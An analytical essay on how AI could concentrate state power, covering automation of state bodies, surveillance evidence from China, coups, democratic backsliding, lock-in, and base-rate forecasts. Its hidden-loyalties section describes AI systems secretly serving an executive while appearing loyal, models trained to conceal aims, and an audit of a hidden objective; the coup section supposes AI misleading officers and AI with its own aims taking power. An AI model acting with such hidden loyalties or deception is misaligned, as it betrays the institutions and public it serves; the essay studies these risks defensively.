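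Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring when a state body is small but important. An electoral commission or a police intelligence unit may employ only a few hundred people, so a government could automate it long before it automated the army or the tax office.

Automation also makes the leader depend on the people who maintain the systems, supply the chips and run the data centres, and they can refuse to cooperate. Unless AI takes over these jobs too, the leader still needs a winning coalition, though a smaller one with different members.

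### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually advances someone else's interests. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this, although a government official or a foreign state might also try. The system would have to advance those interests flexibly, in situations that nobody had planned for, rather than just misbehave when it receives a particular input.

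Someone who wanted to give an AI system a secret loyalty would have to do it without colleagues noticing. The system would then have to pass its customers' tests and reach an important institution. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this secretly with a prominent system, because the training would require many people to do a great deal of technical work. It expects the task to become easier if AI takes over AI development. Fewer people would then see the work, and a disloyal system could help make its successors disloyal.

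Researchers have shown that models can be trained to conceal their aims, though Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. Forethought also cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams of auditors examined a model with a hidden objective. The teams with access to the model's training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors' chances of finding a hidden objective therefore depend heavily on how much access a company gives them.

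Rivalry among powerful people is another obstacle to hidden loyalties. Presidents and generals have much to lose from weapons that secretly obey a company executive, so they have a strong interest in paying for thorough audits. But audits work only if the auditors are competent, and if one company's AI is far ahead of all others, that company may be the only organisation able to examine its products. Hidden loyalties seem the most speculative of these mechanisms because they require a large technical lead, weak outside scrutiny and a person willing to attempt the deception.

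### Exclusive access to advanced AI

A small group could also gain power if it alone had access to the best AI. Forethought focuses on AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as political strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons research. A group with sole access to such AI could plan better than its opponents and find weaknesses they had missed. If everyone had it, rivals could use it to keep one another in check.

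Access to advanced AI could narrow in two ways. First, there might be fewer leading developers, because costs are rising, one company pulls ahead, or a government merges the developers into a single national project. Second, fewer people within a developer might have access. Companies have good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and even from most of their staff, but senior executives or officials may demand an exemption for themselves. Safety restrictions that keep a capability from criminals can then leave it with a few people whom nobody supervises.

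A lead of a few months may not matter much while progress is steady. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates a 40% chance that progress will accelerate sharply once AI can do all the work of AI research. In that case, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. A company four months ahead would then have an advantage like that of the first ChatGPT over GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI released about three years earlier.

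There is also evidence that access is spreading. In a dataset that Forethought cites, only four groups trained models close to the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Forethought notes that each year the cost of developing a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.5, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three. At that rate, two years from now a rival could match today's best model with one-ninth of the computing power.

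Forethought considers these trends weaker than the ones that favour concentration. Both can occur at once, because many organisations can catch up with last year's models while only a few have this year's. The more important uncertainty is whether better AI would be decisive in politics. Even a brilliant plan needs people or machines to carry it out, so exclusive access to better AI is most dangerous in combination with the other mechanisms.

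### Surveillance and censorship

Cheap surveillance makes it more dangerous for a state's opponents to cooperate, because the police can identify people at a protest, follow suspects and discourage others from joining. It doesn't require the state to replace its soldiers or officials. It also needs much less advanced AI than the mechanisms above, and there is direct evidence about its effects.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected news reports from 2014 to 2020 of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats. They combined these with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial-recognition AI. This showed them which prefectures (administrative areas below provinces) had unrest and which bought AI for their police and other security agencies.

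They first tested whether unrest leads governments to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time.

Some other change, such as rapid urban growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people protest but shouldn't otherwise affect how much facial recognition the police buy. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38, but it depends partly on how the statistical method randomly divides the data.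 The median over 100 random divisions was 0.24.

Testing whether the technology works was harder. Prefectures with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually leads to unrest has a smaller effect where security agencies already have more AI. In their basic model, the effect is

0.92 − 0.23 × A

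where A is the stock of security AI, in standard deviations above the average. A prefecture with an average stock has an effect of 0.92, and one with a stock one standard deviation higher has an effect of 0.69, which is a quarter less. The reduction was at least half when agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect. This makes it less likely that places with more AI were calmer simply because their governments were modern and well run. But the security agencies didn't buy AI at random, so other differences between places could still explain the result. The estimate is also imprecise. With all the study's control variables included, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of more than 50%.

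Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Most of the events they counted were local and far from attempts to overthrow the government. Their data end before the spread of language models that can read and summarise huge numbers of messages, so the results provide little evidence about what surveillance of speech can achieve today.

Citizens can use AI too, for example to translate banned articles, find corruption in public records or organise a campaign with few staff. Beraja and colleagues cite research from several countries in which social media helped protest movements and populist parties. How much such tools offset surveillance depends on the country. In a democracy, a small opposition group with good AI may be able to do work that once required a large party. In an autocracy, cameras may still record the group's members, and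 the government can block the services they use.

Surveillance may also give rulers a false picture of the country, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions and officials who fear dismissal hide bad news. AI trained on such information could rate a policy as popular shortly before a revolt. Censorship worsens the problem because public complaints help a central government identify failing local officials. Beraja and colleagues mention this use of complaints as a possible reason reports of local unrest in China have largely escaped censorship.

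A ruler could avoid part of this problem by using AI to read private complaints and to prevent citizens from seeing how many others share them. The government would then learn that a hospital is failing without a public protest. This works less well for discontent with the ruler, which people have the most reason to hide if they know someone may be reading their messages.

### State income that doesn't depend on citizens

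Governments that rely on taxes need productive citizens, but rentier states, which rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, need them less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make ordinary states less dependent on their citizens' productivity too. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the companies that own them, and a government would lose little money if its citizens were poorly educated or unwilling to cooperate.

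Workers have more bargaining power over a government when more of its revenue comes from taxing their pay. If taxes on wages and salaries provided 80% of revenue, a strike by a quarter of all workers, with average pay, would cut revenue by 20% for as long as it lasted. If these taxes provided only 10%, the same strike would cut revenue by 2.5%.

A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen a generous income, which might prevent poverty but wouldn't restore citizens' lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. A government could threaten to withhold payments from its opponents.

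The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so income of this kind doesn't by itself end accountable government. Oil also stays where it is, while AI companies may be able to move their profits or data centres abroad, so a ruler who relied on them for revenue would have to keep their owners satisfied. In selectorate theory's terms, the owners would join the winning coalition. This would limit the ruler's power but wouldn't give any of it back to ordinary taxpayers.

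This mechanism also requires AI to replace most human labour, which may not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled when humans still did half the work, governments would continue to need people's taxes and skills.

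### An AI-enabled coup

A coup could use several of these mechanisms at once. A head of state, a military officer or an executive at an AI company might start one. Most of the scenarios Forethought describes require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons, which someone could then take control of through the chain of command, a hidden loyalty or a cyberattack. In another scenario, a small group secretly builds its own force, which would require automated factories as well as automated research.

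AI could also assist a more conventional coup. Many coups succeed because soldiers and officials believe the outcome is already certain and so don't resist. If most officers relied on the same AI system for advice, anyone who controlled it could mislead all of them at once. This would be a deliberate version of the common-cause failures that worry financial regulators.

After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience are effective only if the new rulers still need people's work. Forethought warns that AI could eventually let the coup's leader replace even the allies who helped carry it out.

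That prospect gives the allies a reason not to help. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains that leaders always have rivals, and must pay their supporters enough that none would do better by joining a rival. A general who lets the president automate the army removes the president's main reason to pay him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect members of a winning coalition to favour institutions in which the leader can't easily replace them.

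Elite rivalry is a serious obstacle to a leader who wants to automate the state, but only while generals and ministers still control something the leader needs. They must also act together to block automation, which is difficult because each may hope to be one of the few the leader keeps. A leader could automate one service at a time and reward the others for accepting it.

### Democratic backsliding

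An elected leader could cause backsliding by using AI to remove checks on their power one by one within existing institutions. This would require neither robots nor a sudden seizure of power, and many of the steps might be legal. Forethought observes that governments often have powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Suppose a tax authority has the right to inspect any company but can inspect only 2% each year. With cheap AI labour and no change in the law, it could inspect all of them, find minor violations almost everywhere, and prosecute only companies that finance the opposition.

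Obedient AI would make such selective enforcement safer for the leader, because it would replace employees who can leak the list of targets or refuse to use it. Obedient AI would matter even more in institutions that exist to limit the leader's power, such as electoral commissions. AI could also create conditions that help leaders who want to weaken democracy. Forethought mentions job losses, international tension and bitter disputes over AI itself, and notes that such upheaval has been linked to both coups and democratic backsliding.

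Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government that doesn't want to end democracy might still adopt AI in ways that weaken it. AI could make administration cheaper, and a state that refuses to use it may fall behind its rivals. Citizens might see less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They could still vote, but as politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret laws and predict protests, elections could come to have little effect on what the state does.

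This outcome partly overlaps with concentration of state power, which, in the sense used here, requires a smaller group of people to gain control. In some of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even politicians lose control of decisions, and power passes to a system that nobody directs. Both developments would weaken citizens, but a government could use its AI to stay in office only if it kept control of that AI.

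Because backsliding is gradual, its opponents have many opportunities to respond. Courts can block a programme, journalists can reveal it, and opposition parties can use the same AI tools to win elections. Slow adoption of AI also helps opponents. These defences are weakest when each step looks like an ordinary improvement in efficiency. A court reviewing a new tax-inspection system may find nothing wrong with it, since the abuse lies in how the government chooses its targets.

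### Entrenchment of an existing autocracy

An autocrat has already removed most formal checks, but still needs people to run the police, the army and the administration, and those people or the public might rebel. AI can reduce both constraints without any change in the constitution, so this route requires the smallest political change of the three.

Beraja and colleagues found a small sign of this among the Chinese police. Departments that bought facial-recognition AI hired fewer new officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. That leaves fewer officers on patrol who might hesitate to confront a crowd. But the study didn't measure loyalty, and the desk officers who analyse the AI's output could still leak information or refuse orders.

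The same study found that repression can spur development of the technology it uses. It examined companies that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the additional products were for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Government purchases can lead to better AI, which the government can then buy and other states can import. Beraja and colleagues add that this cycle isn't inevitable, because autocracies also discourage innovation, for example when entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize their property.

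Time in office may strengthen the effect. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, and that private benefits make up a growing share of the rewards they hand out. The size of the winning coalition mattered more than time in office. If AI helped an autocrat stay in power longer and with fewer supporters, both effects would apply.

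An entrenched ruler still has trouble learning what people think, and the problem may be more severe than in a democracy, where leaders regularly learn this from elections and a free press. Rivalry within the elite also continues. The officials who operate the surveillance system learn secrets about everyone, including the ruler's other supporters, and one of these officials may become the next rival. An autocrat could divide the system among several agencies to prevent this, but each agency would then have only part of the information.

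## How much harm would concentrated state power do?

Suppose that power over a state has already become concentrated. How much harm follows depends on how far the concentration has gone, which these four levels describe:

| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One check on the government is weaker | A court can no longer review detention orders, but elections remain fair |
| 2 | One country has lost competitive elections | The ruling party bans its main rival before every vote |
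| 3 | A government represses people on a mass scale | Security forces imprison or kill hundreds of thousands |
| 4 | One group has durable control of many states or the world | No army, electorate or foreign power can remove the rulers |

A country doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. A new government could begin mass killings within months, and rulers who control many states might kill very few people. The twentieth century provides plenty of evidence about the first three levels but none about the fourth. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that no totalitarian state has come close to global dominance.

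### Income and health without competitive elections

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimated how democracy affects national income. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Their data on political systems record 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes away from it. Their preferred equation is

y(c,t) = β × D(c,t) + γ₁y(c,t−1) + … + γ₄y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

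Here y is the logarithm of income per person in country c and year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for any other state. The next four terms account for income in the previous four years, α for lasting differences between countries, δ for worldwide changes and ε for everything else. The estimate of β means that democracy raises income by about 0.8% at first. Most of each year's gain carries over to the next, so the effect accumulates to

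β / (1 − γ₁ − γ₂ − γ₃ − γ₄) = 0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 35%.

Controlling for past income matters because countries often become democratic after a recession. Without that control, the recession's after-effects look like harm caused by democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this may explain why other researchers reached different conclusions. For instance, a 2005 review by Gerring and colleagues concluded that democracy's net effect on growth was negative or null.

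Other factors that change over time could still affect both politics and income, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes in democracy that they could predict from waves of political change in the surrounding region. In their preferred version of this test, democracy raised income by about 25% over 25 years. But different ways of estimating the basic equation give 25-year effects between 8.5% and 29.5%.

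The equation assumes that losing democracy lowers income as much as gaining it raises income. If so, a country that would have been 20% richer as a democracy ends up about 17% poorer than it could have been. The loss takes a long time to appear. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15. An autocracy, a state whose rulers don't have to win competitive elections, could therefore do serious political harm for a decade before income figures showed a loss.

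Those figures may also be a poor guide to an autocracy that relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracy raises income partly through investment, schooling and health care. That link would weaken if AI made a state's income depend less on its citizens' skills, as described earlier.

*Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kudamatsu, 2012) compared babies born to the same mothers before and after their countries became democratic. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12 per 1,000 births. In a country with a million births a year, that is 12,000 lives annually. A simple comparison between countries would suggest 44,000, because child mortality in the data that Acemoglu and colleagues used averaged 77 per 1,000 births in non-democracies and 33 in democracies. But those democracies were also about four times as rich, and rich countries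 have lower child mortality for many reasons, so the comparison within mothers is fairer.

None of these estimates measures the harm from losing a single check. Acemoglu and colleagues classified each country as either democratic or not, so a democracy that weakened its courts would usually still count as a democracy. They also explain that elections, limits on the executive and broad participation tend to improve together, so their estimate covers the combined effect of all three. Dividing 21% by the number of institutions would not give the harm from losing one, because checks can replace one another. If both a court and a parliamentary committee can stop illegal detentions, losing the court may do little harm until the committee fails too.

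For the first level, it makes more sense to count the people the missing check would have protected. If a government illegally detains 300 people a year because no court can review its orders, those people and their families bear the direct harm. The prisoners won't get back the years they lost, even if a later government restores the court's powers.

### Famine and mass killing

Autocracies have also allowed disasters that democracies usually avoid. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has taken place in a functioning democracy. He explained that a free press reports hunger early and that governments facing elections have a strong incentive to respond. In China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials exaggerated harvests and the state continued to take grain from starving villages. Most estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to 45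 million.

Sen's claim depends on how famine and functioning democracy are defined, and it doesn't extend to chronic hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated that democratic India's death rate in ordinary times was so much higher than China's that it caused as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had. Competitive elections seem to protect people better against a sudden, visible catastrophe than against deaths that rarely make the news.

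Governments have also killed people deliberately. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of about 1.5 to 2 million people through executions, forced labour and starvation. The country had roughly 8 million people, so about a fifth to a quarter of them died in less than four years.

Worldwide totals are much less certain. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, most of them under authoritarian or totalitarian rule. Critics object that he combined published estimates of very uneven quality. His totals also depend on judgements about intent. He originally left out China's famine, but in 2005 he decided Mao's government was responsible for it and added about 38 million deaths. Using his later total and listing famine separately would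 count those deaths twice.

These cases show how severe the third level can become, and that a government can reach it without advanced technology. Most autocracies never kill on this scale, so the cases don't represent the usual harm when a country loses its elections.

### How long autocracies last

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as the set of formal and informal rules that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so one regime can outlast several leaders. On average, leaders stayed in power for about seven years before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long.

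The averages combine types of regime with very different failure rates. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If these rates stayed constant, the average lifetime would be one divided by the rate, or roughly 8 years for a military regime and 50 for a monarchy.

The end of a regime often changes little for the people who live under it. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, and that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Iran replaced a monarchy with a theocracy in 1979 without becoming democratic in between. An estimate of harm should therefore count the years until citizens regain effective checks on power, which may span several regimes. A new autocrat could also inherit the old one's surveillance systems.

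Estimates of how long regimes last also depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, identified more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds since 1789. They counted smaller political changes as the start of a new regime, for example splitting the Iranian monarchy at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, they have 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues have 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods. Average lifetimes calculated from the same history can therefore differ by almost a factor of two.

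Totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, have varied in how long they lasted and how harshly they ruled. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) asks whether their short lives were inherent or accidental. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's rule lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Communist Party held power until 1991, but the state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. China likewise let most people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. In both countries the ruling party outlasted its leader, and the main change was that it treated people less severely.

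### Could AI make rule far more durable?

The argument that it could is about lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set it out in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A ruler or institution could store a detailed record of its goals in digital form. With enough copies and error correction, the record could survive almost indefinitely.
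2. AI systems that share those goals could run the institution. They don't age, and engineers or other AI systems could check them against the original record and replace any that had drifted.
3. If the institution had overwhelming economic and military power, no rival could remove it.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers will be able to build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and that one institution or alliance will become dominant. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years or longer.

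The first difficulty is succession, which Caplan considers the key to the survival of totalitarian rule because a new leader may not share the old one's commitment. Data from Djuve and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since a leader's natural death was the least common way for the regimes they studied to end. But a death can lead to a coup or a reform, which they would record as a different kind of ending, and it can soften a regime without ending it, as Stalin's did.

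AI would solve the problem of succession only if it kept obeying the ruler after his death. An heir who took command of it could change course. If the AI followed fixed instructions instead, it would have to interpret them in situations the ruler never imagined. The ruler's allies also have strong reasons to fight over those instructions while he is alive. In the regimes that Geddes and colleagues call personalist, where one person controls policy and appointments, 69% of leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing power. Allies who expect the same treatment may not let the ruler alone write permanent instructions.

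Competition from other states creates what Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma. A state falls behind its rivals if it isolates its future leaders from foreign ideas, but risks producing reformers if it exposes them. According to Djuve and colleagues, wars and foreign interventions have also ended many regimes. AI might ease the dilemma by supplying a closed country with new technology without its elite having to study or trade abroad. But more open rivals would also have AI, and might use it better because their scientists and officials could report mistakes without fear.

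This obstacle would disappear if one government controlled the world, which is why Caplan sees movement towards world government as the great political danger. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI development could give one country enough of an advantage for the leaders of a coup there to take control everywhere else. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people under a world government could not escape harmful policies by moving to another country. Global control would therefore make rule harsher for each person as well as extending it to more people.

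Technical failure is harder to judge. Error correction can preserve a text perfectly, but it doesn't guarantee that AI systems will keep applying the text as its author intended. Identical copies may also share a flaw that comparing them wouldn't reveal. Someone must have the authority to repair such flaws, and whoever has it could also change the system's goals. A regime could require many independent AI systems to approve every change, which would reduce this danger but make real mistakes slower to fix.

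A regime's collapse through technical failure wouldn't necessarily free anyone. Forethought warns that coup leaders might unknowingly rely on AI with other aims, which could later take power from them. Citizens would not regain control if that happened.

Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but calls it a weak point of his own argument about this century's importance. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* later defended the idea more carefully, but nobody can test it on a real institution.

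For AI to make a regime last 200 years on average, it would have to cut the yearly failure rate to 0.5%, which is a quarter of the historical rate for monarchies and about one twenty-sixth of the rate for military regimes. AI could plausibly prevent many coups and uprisings, which would be enough to add decades to an autocracy's life. The claim that an autocracy could last for many centuries is much stronger, because its rulers would have to keep dealing with succession, foreign rivals and technical faults all at once.

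### Counting person-years

Person-years, the counterpart of the person-days used earlier for outages, measure how many people live under unchecked rule and for how long:

- An autocracy over 50 million people for 20 years amounts to 1 billion person-years.
- A world government without checks, ruling 8 billion people for 200 years, amounts to 1.6 trillion.

The second total is 1,600 times the first. Reach accounts for a factor of 160 and duration for a factor of 10, assuming the population stays constant. If the world government lasted only 14 years, about the average for the regimes Geddes and colleagues studied, the total would fall to 112 billion. If it lasted 10,000 years, the total would be 80 trillion.

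The largest estimates depend almost entirely on how far someone accepts the argument for lock-in, because population size limits how many people are harmed but nothing obvious limits how long the harm lasts. An assessor should show the result for several durations, since a reader given only a total of 1.6 trillion would not see that duration, its most important input, is a guess.

Like person-days, person-years don't measure severity. Khmer Rouge rule over Cambodia killed about a fifth to a quarter of the population, but it comes to about 30 million person-years, only 3% of the total for the 20-year autocracy, which might kill hardly anyone.

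One response is to multiply each total by a weight for severity. The weights would be arbitrary, but it is useful to calculate how different they would have to be to change the ranking. The world government has the larger weighted total unless a year under the national autocracy is more than 1,600 times as bad as a year under the world government. The 20-year autocracy ranks above Cambodia unless a year under the Khmer Rouge was more than about 33 times as bad as a year under a mild autocrat. Many people would say it was, so this second ranking is much less secure.

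### Losses without a common unit

Counts of deaths and financial losses leave out some of the harm, including the loss of self-government, a free press, religious freedom and fair trials. The expert survey discussed earlier used the same category for a global authoritarian lock-in and a $100 billion loss, which implies a dollar value for the lock-in that few people would accept.

Asking people how much money their rights are worth to them doesn't reliably measure the harm of losing those rights. Their answers depend on their income, and people who have never lived without a right may misjudge what losing it would mean. People living under an autocracy may also be afraid to answer honestly.

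For each loss, an assessor can instead record which right was lost, who lost it, for how long, and whether any court or election could restore it. The following invented example compares two countries of 50 million people.

| Loss | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Years without competitive elections | 20 | 4 |
| People killed by the state | 200 | 40,000 |
| Political prisoners at the peak | 3,000 | 150,000 |
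| Independent newspapers | Censored | Closed |
| Courts | Fair except in political cases | Under government control |

Country B is worse on every line except the first. Whether it is worse overall depends on how much Country A's 16 extra years without elections matter compared with B's 39,800 extra deaths and other losses. The assessor can report this and leave the judgement to the decision-makers. If B had also gone 20 years without elections, it would be at least as bad as A on every line, and the assessor could rank the two without weighing one kind of harm against another.

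Labels such as "censored" and "closed" need written criteria so that two assessors would apply them the same way. The labels also show only an order, so scoring them 1 and 2 and adding those scores to the other lines would bring back an exchange rate that nobody had chosen.

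## How likely is it that AI will concentrate state power?

Nobody has a record of AI-enabled coups, but political scientists have long counted ordinary coups and cases in which governments weaken the checks on their power. These counts give a base rate for each kind of event, which is how often it has happened in the past.

### How often coups happen

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. On their data page, they define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the people behind it hold power for at least seven days.

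A country-year is one country observed for one year. If the world had about 145 independent states on average over the period, there were about 8,800 country-years. That would mean 5.2 coup attempts and 2.6 successful coups per 100 country-years.

Coups have since become rarer. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same data, reports 245 removals of leaders by coup from 1950 to 2024. Subtracting the earlier 227 leaves 18 in 14 years, or about 0.7 per 100 country-years with roughly 195 states. This is a quarter of the earlier rate, but the estimate is approximate because the two totals come from different editions of the data. Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions would follow.

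The definition affects the rate too. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another dataset, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, nearly twice as many. It also lists 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The few extra years can't explain the gap, so most of it probably comes from differences in what the researchers count as a coup.

A worldwide average is also a poor guide to any one country. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says mature democracies have been robust against military coups but less so against what he calls executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

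Powell and Thyne's definition excludes executive coups, in which a sitting leader takes more power, because they don't unseat the executive. It also excludes a company executive seizing power from outside the state. The coup rate therefore leaves out some of the ways of taking power that AI might help most. Most of the coups it does count are military. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led a majority of coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians only a small number.

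### How often governments weaken the checks on them

Data on democratic backsliding are closer to what is needed. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on an index that combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to identify countries that are "autocratizing", meaning becoming less democratic or more autocratic. The number of such countries rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of countries becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

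The 44 countries are about a quarter of the 179 that V-Dem classifies, but most of them were already on the list. Only ten were new in 2025, about 7% of the 145 countries that could have joined it, which suggests that a country's chance of starting to backslide in a given year is well below 25%.

Even 7% may be unusually high. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, counted 105 episodes of autocratization in 75 countries between 1970 and 2024. That is about two new episodes a year worldwide, or 1.2 per 100 country-years, assuming an average of 165 countries. The comparison with 2025 is rough because V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, and a decline may begin before the scores show it clearly.

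These episodes also vary greatly in severity. In the United States, according to Nord and colleagues, the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third on V-Dem's scale in 2025, while the electoral parts of democracy remained stable. That matches the first of the four levels of harm described earlier, in which one check is weaker but elections remain fair. Other countries on the list were already autocracies and became harsher. The 7% therefore isn't a direct estimate of the probability that a democracy will lose competitive elections.

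### What past rates say about a new technology

None of these rates measures the effect of AI, which is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Governments weakened courts and censored newspapers long before they could use AI, and many would continue without it.

Suppose a country has a 1.2% chance each year of starting to backslide, and that AI raises this by half, to 1.8%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one episode rises from about 21% to 30%. AI accounts for only the extra nine percentage points, even if governments used AI in every episode.

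The main uncertainty is how large such an increase would be. History helps little, because all the data come from a world in which rulers needed many people to cooperate. In his interview, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so many parts of society opposed how it governed. He thinks a government able to replace those people with AI would not have had to give way. Dean makes the same argument about soldiers, police and taxpayers in *These Parchment Barriers*, which he wrote for an OpenAI blog, though he says the views are his own.

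Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues the opposite, that new dangers usually resemble old ones and that the useful precautions are less novel than people claim. Its writers have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of catastrophe, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. Historical rates need only a modest adjustment if they are right, but if Davidson and Dean are right, those rates are a reasonable guide only until AI can replace soldiers and officials, after which they could be far too low.

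No small group has ever controlled the whole world. This is good evidence that such control was very hard to achieve with past technology, but weaker evidence about a future in which one group might have AI far better than everyone else's.

### The November 2026 estimate

A forecaster who thinks that past rates no longer apply has to build an estimate from possible routes to power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) takes this approach and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Its author, who uses the username "nonplus", published it on the online forum LessWrong, and it also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

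This figure applies only if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) arrives this century. The alignment problem must also have been solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are the ones the author labels A1 and D2.

- In A1, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home, so the remaining obstacle is other countries.
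- In D2, the head of government of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. The politician contributes legal authority and command of the armed forces, and the company contributes the technology.

Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to about 8%, which leaves about 15 percentage points of the roughly 23% total for all other routes. Heads of government account for a majority of the total, so they must be involved in at least 11.5 of those 15 points.

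The author gives the lower figure mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and block it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the same reason. A government starts with far more force than any company, can monitor the company, and can take control of it or threaten to.

A government's own AI project doesn't face this obstacle, but foreign governments may still resist. *AGI and World Government* suggests that they could threaten war or restrict the supply of chipmaking components until the leading country shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). This could prevent A1 even if an autocracy took the lead. Other governments would have to act before the leader's advantage became overwhelming, and they might not know how large it was.

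D2 is harder for foreign governments to notice, because it can begin as an ordinary partnership. A democratic government has good reasons to work with its country's best AI company, for instance on defence. The partnership becomes dangerous when it gives a leader capabilities that the legislature, the courts and rival parties lack. The company might help the leader in order to avoid regulation or keep competitors out.

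Other forecasters think company leaders could be more of a danger. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenarios about the near future of AI, reports its team members' guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, if AI itself doesn't take over. They range from 2% to 20%. The 8% falls within this range, which is wide for colleagues who have studied the same scenarios.

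The threshold of 25 people also affects which outcomes count. One *AI 2027* scenario ends with a committee controlling the most powerful AI. The company's chief executive is one of several members. Nobody becomes a dictator in that ending, so it would not count towards the 2% to 20%. It would count towards the 23% if the committee answered to nobody and had 12 members, but not if it had 30, although most people would have just as little say either way.

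### Gut estimates and their critics

The 23% estimate has wide ranges around it and mixes gut estimates with a simple model, as its author acknowledges. The model's inputs are also gut estimates, though more detailed ones, so the model can make the author's judgements consistent with one another but can't correct them if they are all too high or too low.

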